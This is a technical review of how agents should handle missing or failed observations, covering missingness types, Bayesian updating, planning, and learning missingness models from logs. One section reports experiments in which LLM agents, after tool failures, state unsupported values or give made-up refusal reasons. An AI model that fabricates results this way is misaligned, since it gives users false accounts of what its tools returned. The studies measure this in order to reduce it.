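Sometimes another party withholds a value, as when a patient refuses a test, a company redacts a document, or a database returns a placeholder to a user without the right permission. A rule that hides every salary does not depend on the amount of any particular salary. But a manager who looks at inspection results and releases only the good ones creates self-censored data, because the decision to withhold each result depends on its value. An auditor therefore needs to learn whether the other party applied a fixed rule and whether it knew the value at the time.

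Software can also fail to report because the system it reports on is failing. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, the fault affected the infrastructure behind the company's public status page. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* reports that this delayed the first public notice by about an hour. Grafana Cloud (2025), a service that companies use to monitor their systems, warned that the incident might be affecting all its components, including alerts. An agent that took the lack of a notice or alert as a sign of health could have kept sending work to servers that were down. A timeout should raise the agent's estimate of the probability that the system is failing.

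Some failures leave a wrong value instead of a missing one. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but faulty requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one request with a success code and a wrong result. Some ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which inflated one count by a factor of 691. Six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error, out of the 14 where this could be tested. The log of such a call marks the value as recorded, so any method that starts from a list of missing values will overlook it.

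### What language models do with a failed tool

Three sets of experiments from autumn 2026 tested how agents built on language models respond when tools fail. The experimenters caused the failures in all three, so the results show how the agents react but not why real tools fail.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for values that an agent could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance, and made the tool return something unusable every time. Their main analysis covers 688 requests that were within the tool's stated purpose. A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the result did not support, or refused with a made-up reason. With a typical system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, gave dishonest responses at these rates:

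| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An explicit error or timeout | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The overall rate was 14.1%, but it fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Another language model labelled the responses, and a person checked only 30 of them, but the gap between announced and unannounced failures is too large for a few mislabelled responses to explain.

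Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models on 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases and nine types of fault. Of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. Partial results led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of the runs with that fault. In one run, the agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

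The two studies seem to disagree about truncated results because they truncated them differently. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the value, so the value was visibly missing, while Kaynar and colleagues returned a plausible part of the data. Sethi and colleagues also found no fabrications after timeouts, but Kaynar and colleagues found them after 14.7% of timeouts, probably because their agents could carry on by another route and make mistakes there.

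Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned at a fixed point in the task. Agents fabricated values in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, in about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a denial. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not reduce it with partial results, where the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

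Noticing a bad reading isn't always enough either. Dip and colleagues gave agents a catalogue of 400 records and asked how many met several conditions, while the server misapplied the conditions. Their check tests whether the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the total. If the server ignores the condition, both queries return 400, so the sum is 800 instead of 400. Across seven open models, 74.0% of answers were wrong without the check. When the software warned the agent that the check had failed, 70.1% were still wrong. Also telling the agent that it could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. When the software withheld the bad value and accepted only counts that had passed, 1.7% were wrong. For three newer GPT-5.6 models, 70.2% of answers were wrong without the check and 0.5% with this last protection.

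The drawback was fewer answers, since under a fault the agent mostly reported that it could not determine the count. This is still an improvement for a planner, because a value marked as missing can prompt it to wait or look again.

### Filters that discard surprising readings

An agent's own software may discard a reading that arrived intact. Zollicoffer and colleagues' filter, for example, can discard images that the world model reconstructs badly. For agents with a single camera, the filter flags an image if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above the average in normal conditions. The software then tries to remove the noise and rejects the image only if the cleaned version also fails.

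The missingness therefore depends on the value by design, because the software discards images based on their content. This is harmless if only broken cameras produce strange images. But Zollicoffer and colleagues' list of disturbances includes new classes of objects, and their simulated faults include occlusion, so a real obstacle could count as noise. Their tests do not measure how often this happens, because the faults they injected did not depend on the danger ahead. The researchers do suggest that a policy could respond cautiously to a rejected image, for example by pulling over.

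A similar filter at the passage would make a bad model worse. The surprise of a report can be measured as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. Since 30 of the 840 reports are "blocked", a report of "clear" has a surprise of 0.04 and a report of "blocked" has a surprise of 3.3. A filter with a threshold of 3 would discard all 30 reports of "blocked". The log would then contain 810 reports of "clear" and 190 blanks, and a model retrained on it would predict that the passage is never blocked.

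An older type of filter contributed to the confusion on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The aircraft's systems treated measurements of its angle to the airflow as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. According to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was still stalled, but it had slowed to a speed at which the designers did not trust the sensor, so the crew heard no warning, just as in normal flight.

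Unlike steam, a filter receives the value before rejecting it. The builder can store every rejected reading with its score, withheld from the planner but available to an auditor, and then check how many rejections came before a collision or an emergency stop.

### Evidence about the cause

The usual statistical check on an existing log is Little's test, which the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, recommends it for deciding whether values are MCAR. The test groups the records by which variables are missing and compares the averages of the variables that remain:

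d² = Σⱼ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)ᵀ Σ̂ⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)

For each pattern j of missing values, nⱼ is the number of records, ȳⱼ is the vector of averages of the observed variables, and μ̂ⱼ and Σ̂ⱼ are the means and covariances of those variables estimated from all the data. If the data are MCAR, the averages should differ between patterns only by chance, so d² should be small. In large samples, d² follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of observed variables summed over the patterns, minus the total number of variables.

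For the passage log, this number is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because there is one variable and two patterns, one with a reading and one without. The visits without a reading contain no data to compare. If the robot also recorded humidity on every visit, the test could compare humidity between visits with and without a reading, and steam would probably produce a clear difference. That difference would rule out MCAR, but it would look the same whether missingness depended only on the recorded humidity (MAR) or also on the blockage (MNAR). A small d² does not establish MCAR either, since the log may not include the variable that missingness depends on. The standard test also assumes independent records, and successive readings from one robot are not independent.

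*Metric Hub* suggests modeling the data and the missingness jointly for the remaining cases. The answer then depends on the form of that model, because observed data alone cannot rule out MNAR. The auditor needs information from outside the log to learn more.

The most direct evidence comes from following up some of the gaps. Suppose the robot uses its second sensor on 48 of the 160 silent visits, chosen at random, and finds the way blocked on 21. The estimated share of silent visits with the way blocked is then 44%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 58%, compared with the model's 3.6%. The choice has to be random because a sample taken only when the battery was full or the corridor quiet could have its own bias.

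*An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* reports a follow-up of this kind for patients with advanced lung cancer. Some deaths were missing from the hospital records, and a national death index supplied the dates. Of the patients whose deaths were missing, 39% had last appeared in the records within a month of their death, and 74% within four months. They had dropped out of the data because they were dying. An analysis without the index overstated median survival by about half a month in one treatment group.

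A redundant sensor can continuously follow up on missing readings, as long as it fails for different reasons than the first. A radar that works in steam would help at the passage, but a second copy of the first sensor might not. Both cameras at the end of the Fukushima arm went dark, so neither could show what had happened to the other. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not rely on duplicate sensors, for the same reason.

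Readings that arrive late allow a similar comparison with no extra effort. If they show more blockages than readings that arrive on time, delay depends on the state. Readings that never arrive may be more extreme still, so the late ones are not enough to determine what the missing ones would show.

Finally, an engineer can create gaps on purpose. In *RMIO*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) hide known observations from a team of simulated agents during training, so that a network can learn to correct the world model's estimates against the true values. This measures how well the imputation works for the kind of gap the engineer created. For an audit, the engineer can hide readings from the planner on randomly chosen visits, keep a separate safety stop working, and check afterwards whether the way was blocked. At the passage, the way would be blocked on about 10% of the visits with a deliberate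 gap and 44% of those with a natural one. A difference that large rules out MCAR, and if it persists among visits with the same recorded history, it also rules out MAR.

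## Check whether the missingness can be ignored

Once an auditor has classified the gaps, the builder has to decide whether the agent needs a model of the missingness. That depends on which of three tasks the agent is doing: updating its belief when a reading fails to arrive, planning for readings it may not get, or learning its world model from a log with missing entries. If the data are MAR, the agent can ignore the missingness when it updates its belief but not when it plans, and it can do so when it learns only under a further condition. If the data are MNAR, ignoring the missingness can cause errors in all three tasks.

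### Updating a belief

*Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) distinguishes between something being true and the agent observing that it is true. In the Monty Hall game, a contestant picks door A out of three, and the host opens door B to show a goat. The prize is now twice as likely to be behind C as behind A, because the host never opens the contestant's door or the door with the prize. If the prize is behind C, he had to open B, whereas if it is behind A, he would have opened B only half the time. If the contestant considered only the fact that B hides a goat, and not how the host chose B, A and C would seem equally likely.

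Jaeger then changes the rule so that the host opens one of the two goat doors at random before the contestant names a door. The contestant still sees a goat behind door B, but now A and C are equally likely to have the prize. Similarly, what an agent can infer from a missing sensor reading depends on the rule that made it missing.

That rule can go directly into Bayes' rule. Let M(z | s′) be the probability that state s′ produces the observation z, including its gaps, and let b̄(s′) be the probability the agent gave to s′ after its last action but before the observation. For sensors that are either correct or silent, the new belief is

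b′(s′) = M(z | s′) b̄(s′) / Σᵤ M(z | u) b̄(u)

A state fits an observation if it agrees with every value that arrived. States that do not fit have M = 0. Wendland and colleagues define MAR as the case where, for each observation, all the states that fit it produce it with the same probability, p. For those states the formula becomes

b′(s′) = p b̄(s′) / (p Σᵤ b̄(u)) = b̄(s′) / Σᵤ b̄(u)

where the sums run only over states that fit. The factor p cancels. The agent can rule out the states that do not fit, rescale the rest, and never know how often readings go missing.

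In a medical example from Jaeger, a clinic runs a second test only on patients whose first test is positive. When the first test is negative, the second result is always missing, whether it would have been positive or negative. The fact that it is missing therefore adds no information about the second result beyond what the first result provides.

According to a theorem that Jaeger restates, ruling out states and rescaling gives the right belief after every possible observation if and only if all the states that fit an observation are equally likely to produce it. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show in *Updating Probabilities* that this condition holds rather rarely when the possible observations overlap. In their example, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If c is to be spared, the jailer has to say "b". For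 rescaling to work after "b", he must also say "b" whenever a is to be spared. But then a could infer from the answer "c" that he is certain to die, while rescaling would still give him an even chance of survival. No rule the jailer could follow makes rescaling right after both answers.

A sensor that fails equally often in every state meets the condition for ignoring missing readings. When the failure rate depends on the state, *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to conditioning in a sample space that cannot represent how readings go missing, rather than to conditioning itself. A world model has this defect if it represents "blocked" and "clear" but not whether the sensor reports.

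### One silence, then another

At the passage, a silence fits both states, but its probability is 0.7 when the way is blocked and 0.1 when it is clear, so the factor does not cancel. With the true base rate of 0.10, the probability that the way is blocked after a silence is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.16 = 0.4375

which matches the 70 blocked visits among the 160 silent ones. The calculation is easier in odds. The odds of blocked to clear start at 1:9. A silence is seven times as likely when the way is blocked, so the odds become 7:9.

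Now suppose the robot stays where it is and checks again. The passage has not changed, and the sensor is silent a second time, independently of the first. The odds are multiplied by seven again, to 49:9, and the probability rises to 49/58, or 0.845. A robot that ignores silences does not change its belief at all. The table compares four robots, which differ in where their starting probability comes from and in whether they use silence as evidence:

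| Starting probability | Uses silence as evidence | At the start | After one silence | After two silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True base rate | Yes | 0.100 | 0.438 | 0.845 |
| True base rate | No | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Learned from reports | Yes | 0.036 | 0.206 | 0.645 |
| Learned from reports | No | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The robot in the last row makes two mistakes. It learned its starting odds from a log in which 30% of blocked visits and 90% of clear ones produced a report, so those odds are a third of the true odds. It then leaves out the factor of seven when it updates on silence. After one silence, its odds are therefore too low by a factor of 21, and correcting only one of the mistakes would still leave its belief wrong.

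If p is the probability that the way is blocked, proceeding has an expected reward of 10 − 60p. Ignoring the second sensor, proceeding beats waiting only when p is below 1/6. The robot in the last row predicts a reward of 7.86 from proceeding after a silence but earns −16.25 on average. Over 1,000 visits, it predicts about 6 collisions and has 70. The robot that uses the true base rate but ignores silence predicts 16 collisions and also has 70. After two silences, proceeding has an expected reward of −40.7, but both of these robots would still proceed. The robot in the third row correctly waits after one silence, but only because its incorrect estimate of 0.206 happens to be above 1/6.

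The figure of 0.845 assumes that the two silences are independent given the state of the passage. If a sensor that has failed once stays silent for the rest of the visit, the second silence is certain whether or not there is an obstacle, and the probability stays at 0.4375. If a robot checks ten times a second and multiplies the odds of an obstacle by seven after each silence, one loose cable would soon make it nearly certain that there is an obstacle.

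### Planning ahead

An agent that plans has to consider what it will know later, and this depends on which readings will arrive. Wendland and colleagues point out that planning therefore requires the missingness probabilities even under MAR. Before acting, the agent needs the probability of each observation it might receive:

P(z | b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) M(z | s′)

Nothing here is divided by M, so p does not cancel. These probabilities determine how likely the agent is to reach each belief, and a plan's value is an average over those beliefs.

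Take a different passage, where the way is blocked one time in ten in any weather. The sensor there is silent on 10% of dry days and 70% of humid days, whether or not the way is blocked, and the robot always knows the humidity. This is MAR, so after a silence the probability of a blocked way is 0.10 on both kinds of day. With the same payoffs, and only proceeding or waiting to choose from, the robot should then proceed, for an expected reward of 4. When the sensor reports, the robot proceeds if the way is clear and waits if it isn't, which is worth 9 on average. If m is the chance of silence, going to the passage is worth

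(1 − m) × 9 + m × 4 = 9 − 5m

That is 8.5 on a dry day and 5.5 on a humid one. If a detour is always worth 7, the robot should take it on humid days and use the passage on dry ones. A robot that ignored the missingness would always have the right belief but could still choose the wrong route.

Experiments by Wendland and colleagues support this. They computed baseline policies by assuming that each feature goes missing half the time, independently of everything else. In both simulated environments, an intensive care unit and a chase between a predator and its prey, policies that used missingness probabilities estimated from logs did better than this baseline when the data were MAR and the estimation method used the correct assumption about them. The baseline's assumption is a form of MAR, so it leads to the same belief after the same readings. The difference in reward must therefore come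 from planning.

Dreamer's training loss has no term for missingness, so its imagined sequences contain no information about how often the robot will lose a reading. Even if its belief after each gap were right, Dreamer would have no basis for choosing a route where the sensor works better.

### Learning the model

Rubin's conditions for likelihood-based inference apply when the agent learns its model from a log. Let θ stand for the parameters that describe the world and φ for those that describe the missingness. The observed values are y_obs, the missing ones y_mis, and m records which are missing. The full likelihood averages over the missing values:

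L(θ, φ) = ∫ p(y_obs, y_mis | θ) p(m | y_obs, y_mis, φ) dy_mis

Under MAR, the missingness factor does not involve y_mis, so it can move outside the integral:

L(θ, φ) = p(m | y_obs, φ) · p(y_obs | θ)

Only the last factor contains θ, so the θ that maximises it also maximises the full likelihood. This requires Rubin's other condition, that the two sets of parameters are distinct, meaning that any value of θ can go with any value of φ. A robot whose battery voltage sets both its speed and its rate of sensor failure would violate it, because the failures would carry information about how the robot moves.

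Speekenbrink and Visser (2025), in *State-Dependent Missingness in Hidden Markov Models*, show what changes when a hidden state affects the missingness. A hidden Markov model describes a state that moves between a few possible values and produces a reading at each step. If the state also sets the chance of a gap, the likelihood becomes

L(θ, φ) = Σₛ p(m | s, φ) p(y_obs, s | θ)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of hidden states. The missingness factor differs from one sequence to another, so it cannot move outside the sum. A gap now affects which sequences are plausible, and through them the estimate of θ.

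Many methods still leave this factor out. In *Fast Gibbs Sampling on Bayesian Hidden Markov Model with Missing Observations*, Li, Yu and Fan (2026) assume ignorable missingness throughout. Their algorithm removes each unobserved step and its hidden state from the calculation, so two readings k steps apart are linked by Aᵏ, where A is the matrix of transition probabilities for one step. The calculation uses the length of a gap but takes no information from the fact that readings are missing. The work in each round is proportional to the number of readings that arrived, so the method runs faster when more are missing. Li and colleagues mention health records, where patients visit irregularly, as a common source of such gaps. In the Boston hospitals that Agniel and colleagues studied, whether a doctor had ordered a test often predicted survival, so assuming ignorable missingness in such records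 could bias the answer.

Speekenbrink and Visser used simulations to measure how much accuracy is lost by ignoring such gaps. They generated 1,000 data sets from a process with three hidden states, in which readings went missing 5%, 25% or 50% of the time depending on the state. A model that assumed MAR identified 53.1% of the hidden states correctly, and one that let missingness depend on the state identified 62.9%. They estimated that the best possible accuracy was 66.5% for the state-dependent model, given the true parameters, and about 58.1% for the MAR model. Ignoring missingness in updating alone therefore lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points, even when everything else in the model is correct.

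When readings went missing 25% of the time in every state, the two models did equally well, at 55.6%. Adding state-dependent missingness to a model therefore did almost no harm when it was unnecessary. However, Speekenbrink and Visser started the fitting from the true parameter values, which nobody has in practice. They also found that the missingness model needs to include other influences on missingness, such as time, or their effects can be mistaken for effects of the state.

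They then applied the method to a trial of schizophrenia drugs with 437 patients. Patients with less severe symptoms were more likely to drop out. An analysis that ignored this could make the drugs look less effective than they were, because patients who had improved were missing from the later measurements. An agent that learned from these records would underestimate how well the treatment works.

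### What the agent remembers

Whether data are MAR depends on what the agent or its model conditions on. Missing blood pressures could be MAR if the record included each patient's sex, and readings that are MNAR for an agent with a short memory can be MAR for one that remembers more.

Suppose the robot passes a humidity meter at the entrance to the corridor, a minute before it reaches the passage. The meter shows steam on 192 of the 1,000 visits. In steam, the sensor at the passage is silent five times out of six, whether or not the way is blocked, and without steam it always reports. These numbers divide up the original 1,000 visits without changing any of the totals:

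| | Blocked, report | Blocked, silent | Clear, report | Clear, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam at the entrance | 14 | 70 | 18 | 90 |
| No steam | 16 | 0 | 792 | 0 |

As before, the data are MNAR for a robot that uses only its latest reading, but they are MAR if it remembers the humidity. The way was blocked on 14 of the 32 steamy visits with a report (43.75%), the same share as among the silent visits. A model trained only on reports, but with the earlier humidity as an input, therefore predicts the right probability during a silence without modeling the missingness. To plan, the robot would still need to know that steam silences the sensor five times out of six.

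This works only because the log includes some reports from steamy visits. No amount of history helps if the value itself causes the gap, as with the pallet in front of the lens, and nothing in the record gave any sign of that value.

The model has to use the right variable, so recording it is not enough. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* illustrates this with young cancer patients who wore fitness trackers. People may be more likely to wear a tracker when they are active, and both vary with the time of day. If the hour fully explains the connection, missingness is ignorable given the hour. But a standard hidden Markov model has the same transition probabilities at noon and at midnight, so it cannot use the hour even when the log contains it. The researchers therefore built a model whose transition probabilities change with the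 hour.

To test it, the researchers artificially deleted readings from the almost complete records of five patients. When the deletions did not depend on the hour, the two models filled the gaps about equally well. The more the deletions depended on the hour, the more the new model outperformed the standard one, especially when more readings were missing. In the real data, which covered 36 patients, the standard model estimated more steps and higher heart rates than the new one, as expected if patients wore their trackers more when they were active. The test does not show that accounting for the hour is enough for real patients, because the researchers made the deletions depend on nothing else. For example, if a patient puts her tracker on only when she is about to go for a run, the hour does not explain the gaps on days she doesn't run.

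### Relative ignorability

An agent can also have a wrong belief and still choose the right action. Statisticians already had a similar idea: *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* (2017) considers when an analyst who needs only some of a model's parameters can ignore the missingness. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, applies the idea to agents that learn from rewards, under the name *relative ignorability*. Missing components z_m of the data Z are relatively ignorable for an estimator ĝ if leaving them out does not change its expected value:

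E[ĝ(θ, Z without z_m)] = E[ĝ(θ, Z)]

In Bleile's informal version, leaving the components out does not change the estimated best action. Suppose a doctor must choose between chemotherapy and immunotherapy without knowing a patient's genetic markers. She can still choose well if the markers affect how fast the disease progresses but not which treatment works better, though she cannot if a mutation makes immunotherapy the better choice.

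The main theorem concerns *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run reward Q(x, a) of taking action a in observed situation x. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation x′:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Bleile argues that, under four assumptions, Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for the complete state even though the agent sees only part of it. The missing components must be relatively ignorable for the quantity that Q-learning estimates. The step sizes α must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must try every action in every observed situation infinitely often. Finally, the missing components must have a well-defined distribution given the observed ones.

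The proof has two weak points. First, it shows that the update errors average to zero given everything the agent has observed, but this follows from Bleile's definition of the update target and does not use relative ignorability. Second, that target depends on the whole observed history, whereas the fixed point Q-learning is supposed to reach depends only on the present observation. The two agree only if the past adds no information about the hidden part beyond what the present observation gives, which is false for anything that lingers, such as steam.

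The other weak point is the final step, where relative ignorability is meant to make the fixed point optimal for the complete state. This does not follow under the informal version. Suppose a robot can close a steam valve, for a reward of −1, before it walks to a passage. The passage will be clear if it closes the valve and blocked if it doesn't. Once there, the robot cannot see whether the passage is clear and can only go forward, for a reward of +10 if it is clear or −50 if it is blocked. Closing the valve and then going forward is best, and neither action depends on anything hidden. But Q-learning stores a single value for "at the passage", averaged over clear and blocked visits. Both choices at the valve lead to that same value, so leaving the valve open looks better by 1, and the robot learns to walk into the obstacle. It would avoid this mistake if its observed situation included its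 own last action.

The formal definition may exclude this case, since knowing the hidden state would change the expected update at the valve. But if it does, the condition nearly assumes what the theorem is meant to prove, and a builder would need the complete state to check it.

Bleile's simulation uses a grid of four squares, with rewards of +10 for reaching the goal, −5 for a trap and −0.1 per step. The agent sees its position but never sees a second variable, the "mode". Q-learning earned an average of 9.79 per episode when the mode had no effect, and 7.06 when one mode reversed the direction of every move. Bleile concludes that Q-learning succeeds if and only if the missing components are relatively ignorable.

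The simulation supports much less than that. In the successful case, position alone determines what happens next, so ordinary Q-learning theory already predicts success. The simulation did not include the interesting case, where a hidden variable affects the future but not the best action. The step size was a constant 0.1, which violates the theorem's condition. One failure in the other case does not prove the "only if". The mode is missing at every step, so the simulation does not test what happens when readings disappear more often in some states than in others. Bleile acknowledges that deciding whether the condition holds takes domain knowledge or empirical validation, and leaves automatic detection to future work.

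The underlying idea is still useful for a single choice, even when the best action depends on the hidden value. Suppose the way is blocked on only 1% of visits and everything else at the passage stays the same. One silence raises the probability of a blockage from 0.01 to 0.066. This is still below 1/6, so a robot choosing between proceeding and waiting should proceed, and it can safely ignore the silence. A second independent silence raises the probability to 0.33, so the robot should wait and can no longer ignore the silences.

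## Learn the missingness process where the data allow it

A robot that cannot ignore missing observations needs to know how often each state causes them. Wendland and colleagues developed *missingness-MDPs* for planners that must learn these rates from a log.

A missingness-MDP is a POMDP in which the state is a list of features, such as a patient's temperature and heart rate, and an observation gives, for each feature, either its true value or a blank. The *missingness function* M(z | s) is the probability of observing z in state s. The planner is given the states, actions, rewards and transition function T, but must learn M from a log of past observations and actions. The policy that produced the log must have had some chance of visiting every reachable state.

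The agent never receives a wrong value, which makes M easier to learn than the observation function of a general POMDP. Suppose a robot knows that a passage is blocked at random on half of all visits, and it sees a red lamp beside the passage on 30% of visits. The lamp could be red on 60% of blocked visits and never on clear ones, or the reverse, or on 30% of both. All three would produce the same log, so the robot cannot learn how the lamp relates to the blockages. But if a sensor that is never wrong reports "blocked" on 30% of visits, it must be reporting 60% of the blockages.

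Some missingness functions still cannot be learned from a log alone. Wendland and colleagues limit their algorithms to the kinds of missingness function that earlier work had shown to be identifiable, and describe the assumptions with diagrams taken from Mohan and Pearl.

### Missingness graphs

Mohan and Pearl explain *missingness graphs* with a school study of age, gender and obesity. School records supply every student's age and gender, but some students do not reveal their weight. The graph has a node for each variable and another for the *missingness indicator* R, which shows whether a student's obesity status is missing. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. Three explanations for the missing weights lead to three graphs:

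| Why weights are missing | Arrow into R | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Students accidentally lose their questionnaires | None | MCAR |
| Teenagers rebel and refuse to answer | From age | MAR |
| Obese students are embarrassed | From obesity | MNAR, self-censoring |

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one, since the effect of a drawn arrow may be tiny. In the second graph, the only arrow into R comes from age, so among students of the same age, obese students must be as likely as others to reveal their weight. The analyst can then estimate the rate of obesity in each age group from the students who answered. The third graph does not allow this. Mohan and Pearl show that no method can recover the joint distribution of the three variables from such data, however large the sample.

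Data usually cannot show whether the graph should have an arrow from a variable's value to its own missingness indicator, but an arrow to another variable's indicator is sometimes testable. If temperature is unrelated to whether a nurse records the heart rate, then among patients with a recorded temperature, those with and without a recorded heart rate should have similar temperatures.

Even under MNAR, the full distribution can be identifiable. For example, heart rate might affect whether temperature is missing, and temperature might affect whether heart rate is missing. *Full Law Identification In Graphical Models Of Missing Data* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser, 2020) proves that the joint distribution of the data and the missingness is identifiable if certain probabilities are above zero and the graph contains neither self-censoring nor a *colluder*. In a colluder, both the value of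 one variable and whether it was recorded affect whether a second variable goes missing. *MissNODAG* (2024), which presents a method for learning causal graphs from incomplete data, states the result as "if and only if".

Suppose a nurse decides whether to take a patient's heart rate by looking at the thermometer, or by feeling the patient's forehead if the thermometer fails. Temperature affects her decision either way, but perhaps not equally, and we cannot learn from the log how it affected her when the thermometer failed. This structure is called a colluder. If the thermometer failed at random and she tossed a coin to decide whenever it did, the data would be MAR.

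*Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) still relies on three such restrictions: no self-censoring, no effect of one indicator on another, and no hidden common cause behind an indicator. Steam at the passage violates the last restriction, because it causes both the blockage and the missing observation, and the robot does not record the steam. Mohan and Pearl draw a hidden common cause as a two-headed arrow. Such an arrow between a value and its own indicator prevents recovery, just as a direct arrow does.

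### Three ways to count

Wendland and colleagues' first algorithm, for MCAR data, computes the share of log entries with each pattern of blanks and uses the same shares for every state.

The second algorithm is for *simple MAR*, where missingness can depend only on features that never go missing. It groups the entries by the values of those features and computes the share of each missingness pattern within each group. It assumes that a feature with no blanks in the log never goes missing, which may be wrong if the log is short. Simple MAR is narrower than MAR. For example, the nurse who tosses a coin produces MAR data that none of the three algorithms can handle in general, because temperature affects her decision only when she can read it.

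The third algorithm, AIMI, also works for some MNAR data. For each feature and each combination of values of the other features, it finds the entries that record all of those values and computes how often the feature is missing.

Suppose a log contains 200 entries with a high recorded heart rate and 400 with a low one, and temperature is missing from 120 of the high entries and 40 of the low ones. AIMI estimates that temperature goes missing with probability 120/200 = 0.6 when the heart rate is high and 40/400 = 0.1 when it is low. It leaves out entries without a heart rate, since they belong to neither group. It multiplies the probabilities for the separate features to get the probability of a whole observation.

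The planner can use these rates when the heart rate is missing too. For any given temperature, a missing temperature reading multiplies by six the odds that the heart rate is high rather than low. If those odds were 1:2 before, they become 3:1.

AIMI requires *independence*, meaning that whether one feature is missing does not affect whether another is. Suppose the two instruments share a cable that fails 20% of the time, losing both readings. The log has a heart rate only when the cable is working, so the estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 would apply only at those times. The true overall rates would be 0.68 and 0.28.

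AIMI also needs *no self-censoring*. Suppose that at a high heart rate, 80 temperatures are recorded, 40 of them fevers, and 120 are missing. The missing temperatures could all be fevers, in which case 75% of fevers and no normal temperatures went missing, or they could all be normal, in which case 75% of normal temperatures and no fevers did. AIMI would estimate a missingness rate of 60% for both fevers and normal temperatures in either case.

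The last requirement, *positivity*, is that each feature has some chance of being recorded in every state. If the monitor always failed at very high heart rates, AIMI would have no entries to learn from about how such heart rates affect temperature readings.

### What the guarantees cost

For the second and third algorithms, Wendland and colleagues prove that a large enough log will, with any chosen level of confidence, bring every estimated probability within any chosen distance of the true one. The assumptions about missingness must hold. For a single rate, the number of usable entries n must satisfy

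n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − δ)) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the confidence. Estimating a rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 entries, and to within 0.01 takes 18,445. By this formula, the 200 entries with a high heart rate determine the rate of 0.6 to within about 0.10, and the 400 with a low heart rate determine the rate of 0.1 to within about 0.07.

The proof mistakenly divides the confidence δ among the rates to make the guarantee cover all of them at once. It should divide the probability of error, 1 − δ. The theorem still holds after the correction, but the required number of entries changes. For 200 rates, each group now needs 1,798 entries for a precision of 0.05. If a combination of values occurs at 1% of steps and the sensors record all of it half the time, the log must contain about 360,000 steps to supply that many entries.

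A builder can use a missingness graph to reduce the number of groups. If the graph has no arrow from a feature to a given indicator, AIMI can merge the groups that differ only in that feature. In the simulated intensive care unit described below, the features other than infection severity have 200 combinations of values. If only heart rate affected whether the severity was missing, ten groups would be enough.

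Another theorem shows that, given enough data, the planner can find a policy whose expected reward is within any chosen distance of the best possible, with the chosen confidence. It needs more precise estimates of M than this distance suggests, because errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions. It also needs to know a lower limit on the smallest missingness probability to distinguish a blank that never occurs from a rare one.

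Wendland and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples is very large in practice, and their experiments do not always reach it. They add a small constant to every count because a pattern absent from the log would otherwise have probability zero, and the belief update could fail when the agent encountered it.

### The ICU and the predator

In *ICU*, the first of the two simulated environments, a doctor treats an infection that changes at random. The doctor can wait, give antibiotics or order a test that may reveal the infection's severity. Temperature is always recorded, but heart rate is sometimes missing. The test's chance of success depends on temperature in the simple MAR version and on heart rate in the identifiable MNAR version. In the unidentifiable version, it also depends on severity, which makes severity self-censoring.

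In *Predator*, the agent chases prey across a grid and sometimes loses sight of it. In the MCAR version, the chance of seeing the prey is constant. In the simple MAR version, the agent sees better from mountains, and in the unidentifiable version, the prey can hide in jungle.

Wendland and colleagues used random actions to generate logs of 10 to 10 million observations, with 20 logs of each size. For each log, they estimated M and computed a policy with SARSOP, a standard POMDP solver. They scored the policies on a scale where 1 is the policy computed from the true M and 0 is the baseline that assumes every feature goes missing half the time. This scale does not show how much the two differ in reward. For comparison, they also ran two methods that do not estimate M: PPO, which learns a policy by trial and error, and POMCP, which plans by simulating possible futures.

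| Missingness | ICU | Predator |
|---|---|---|
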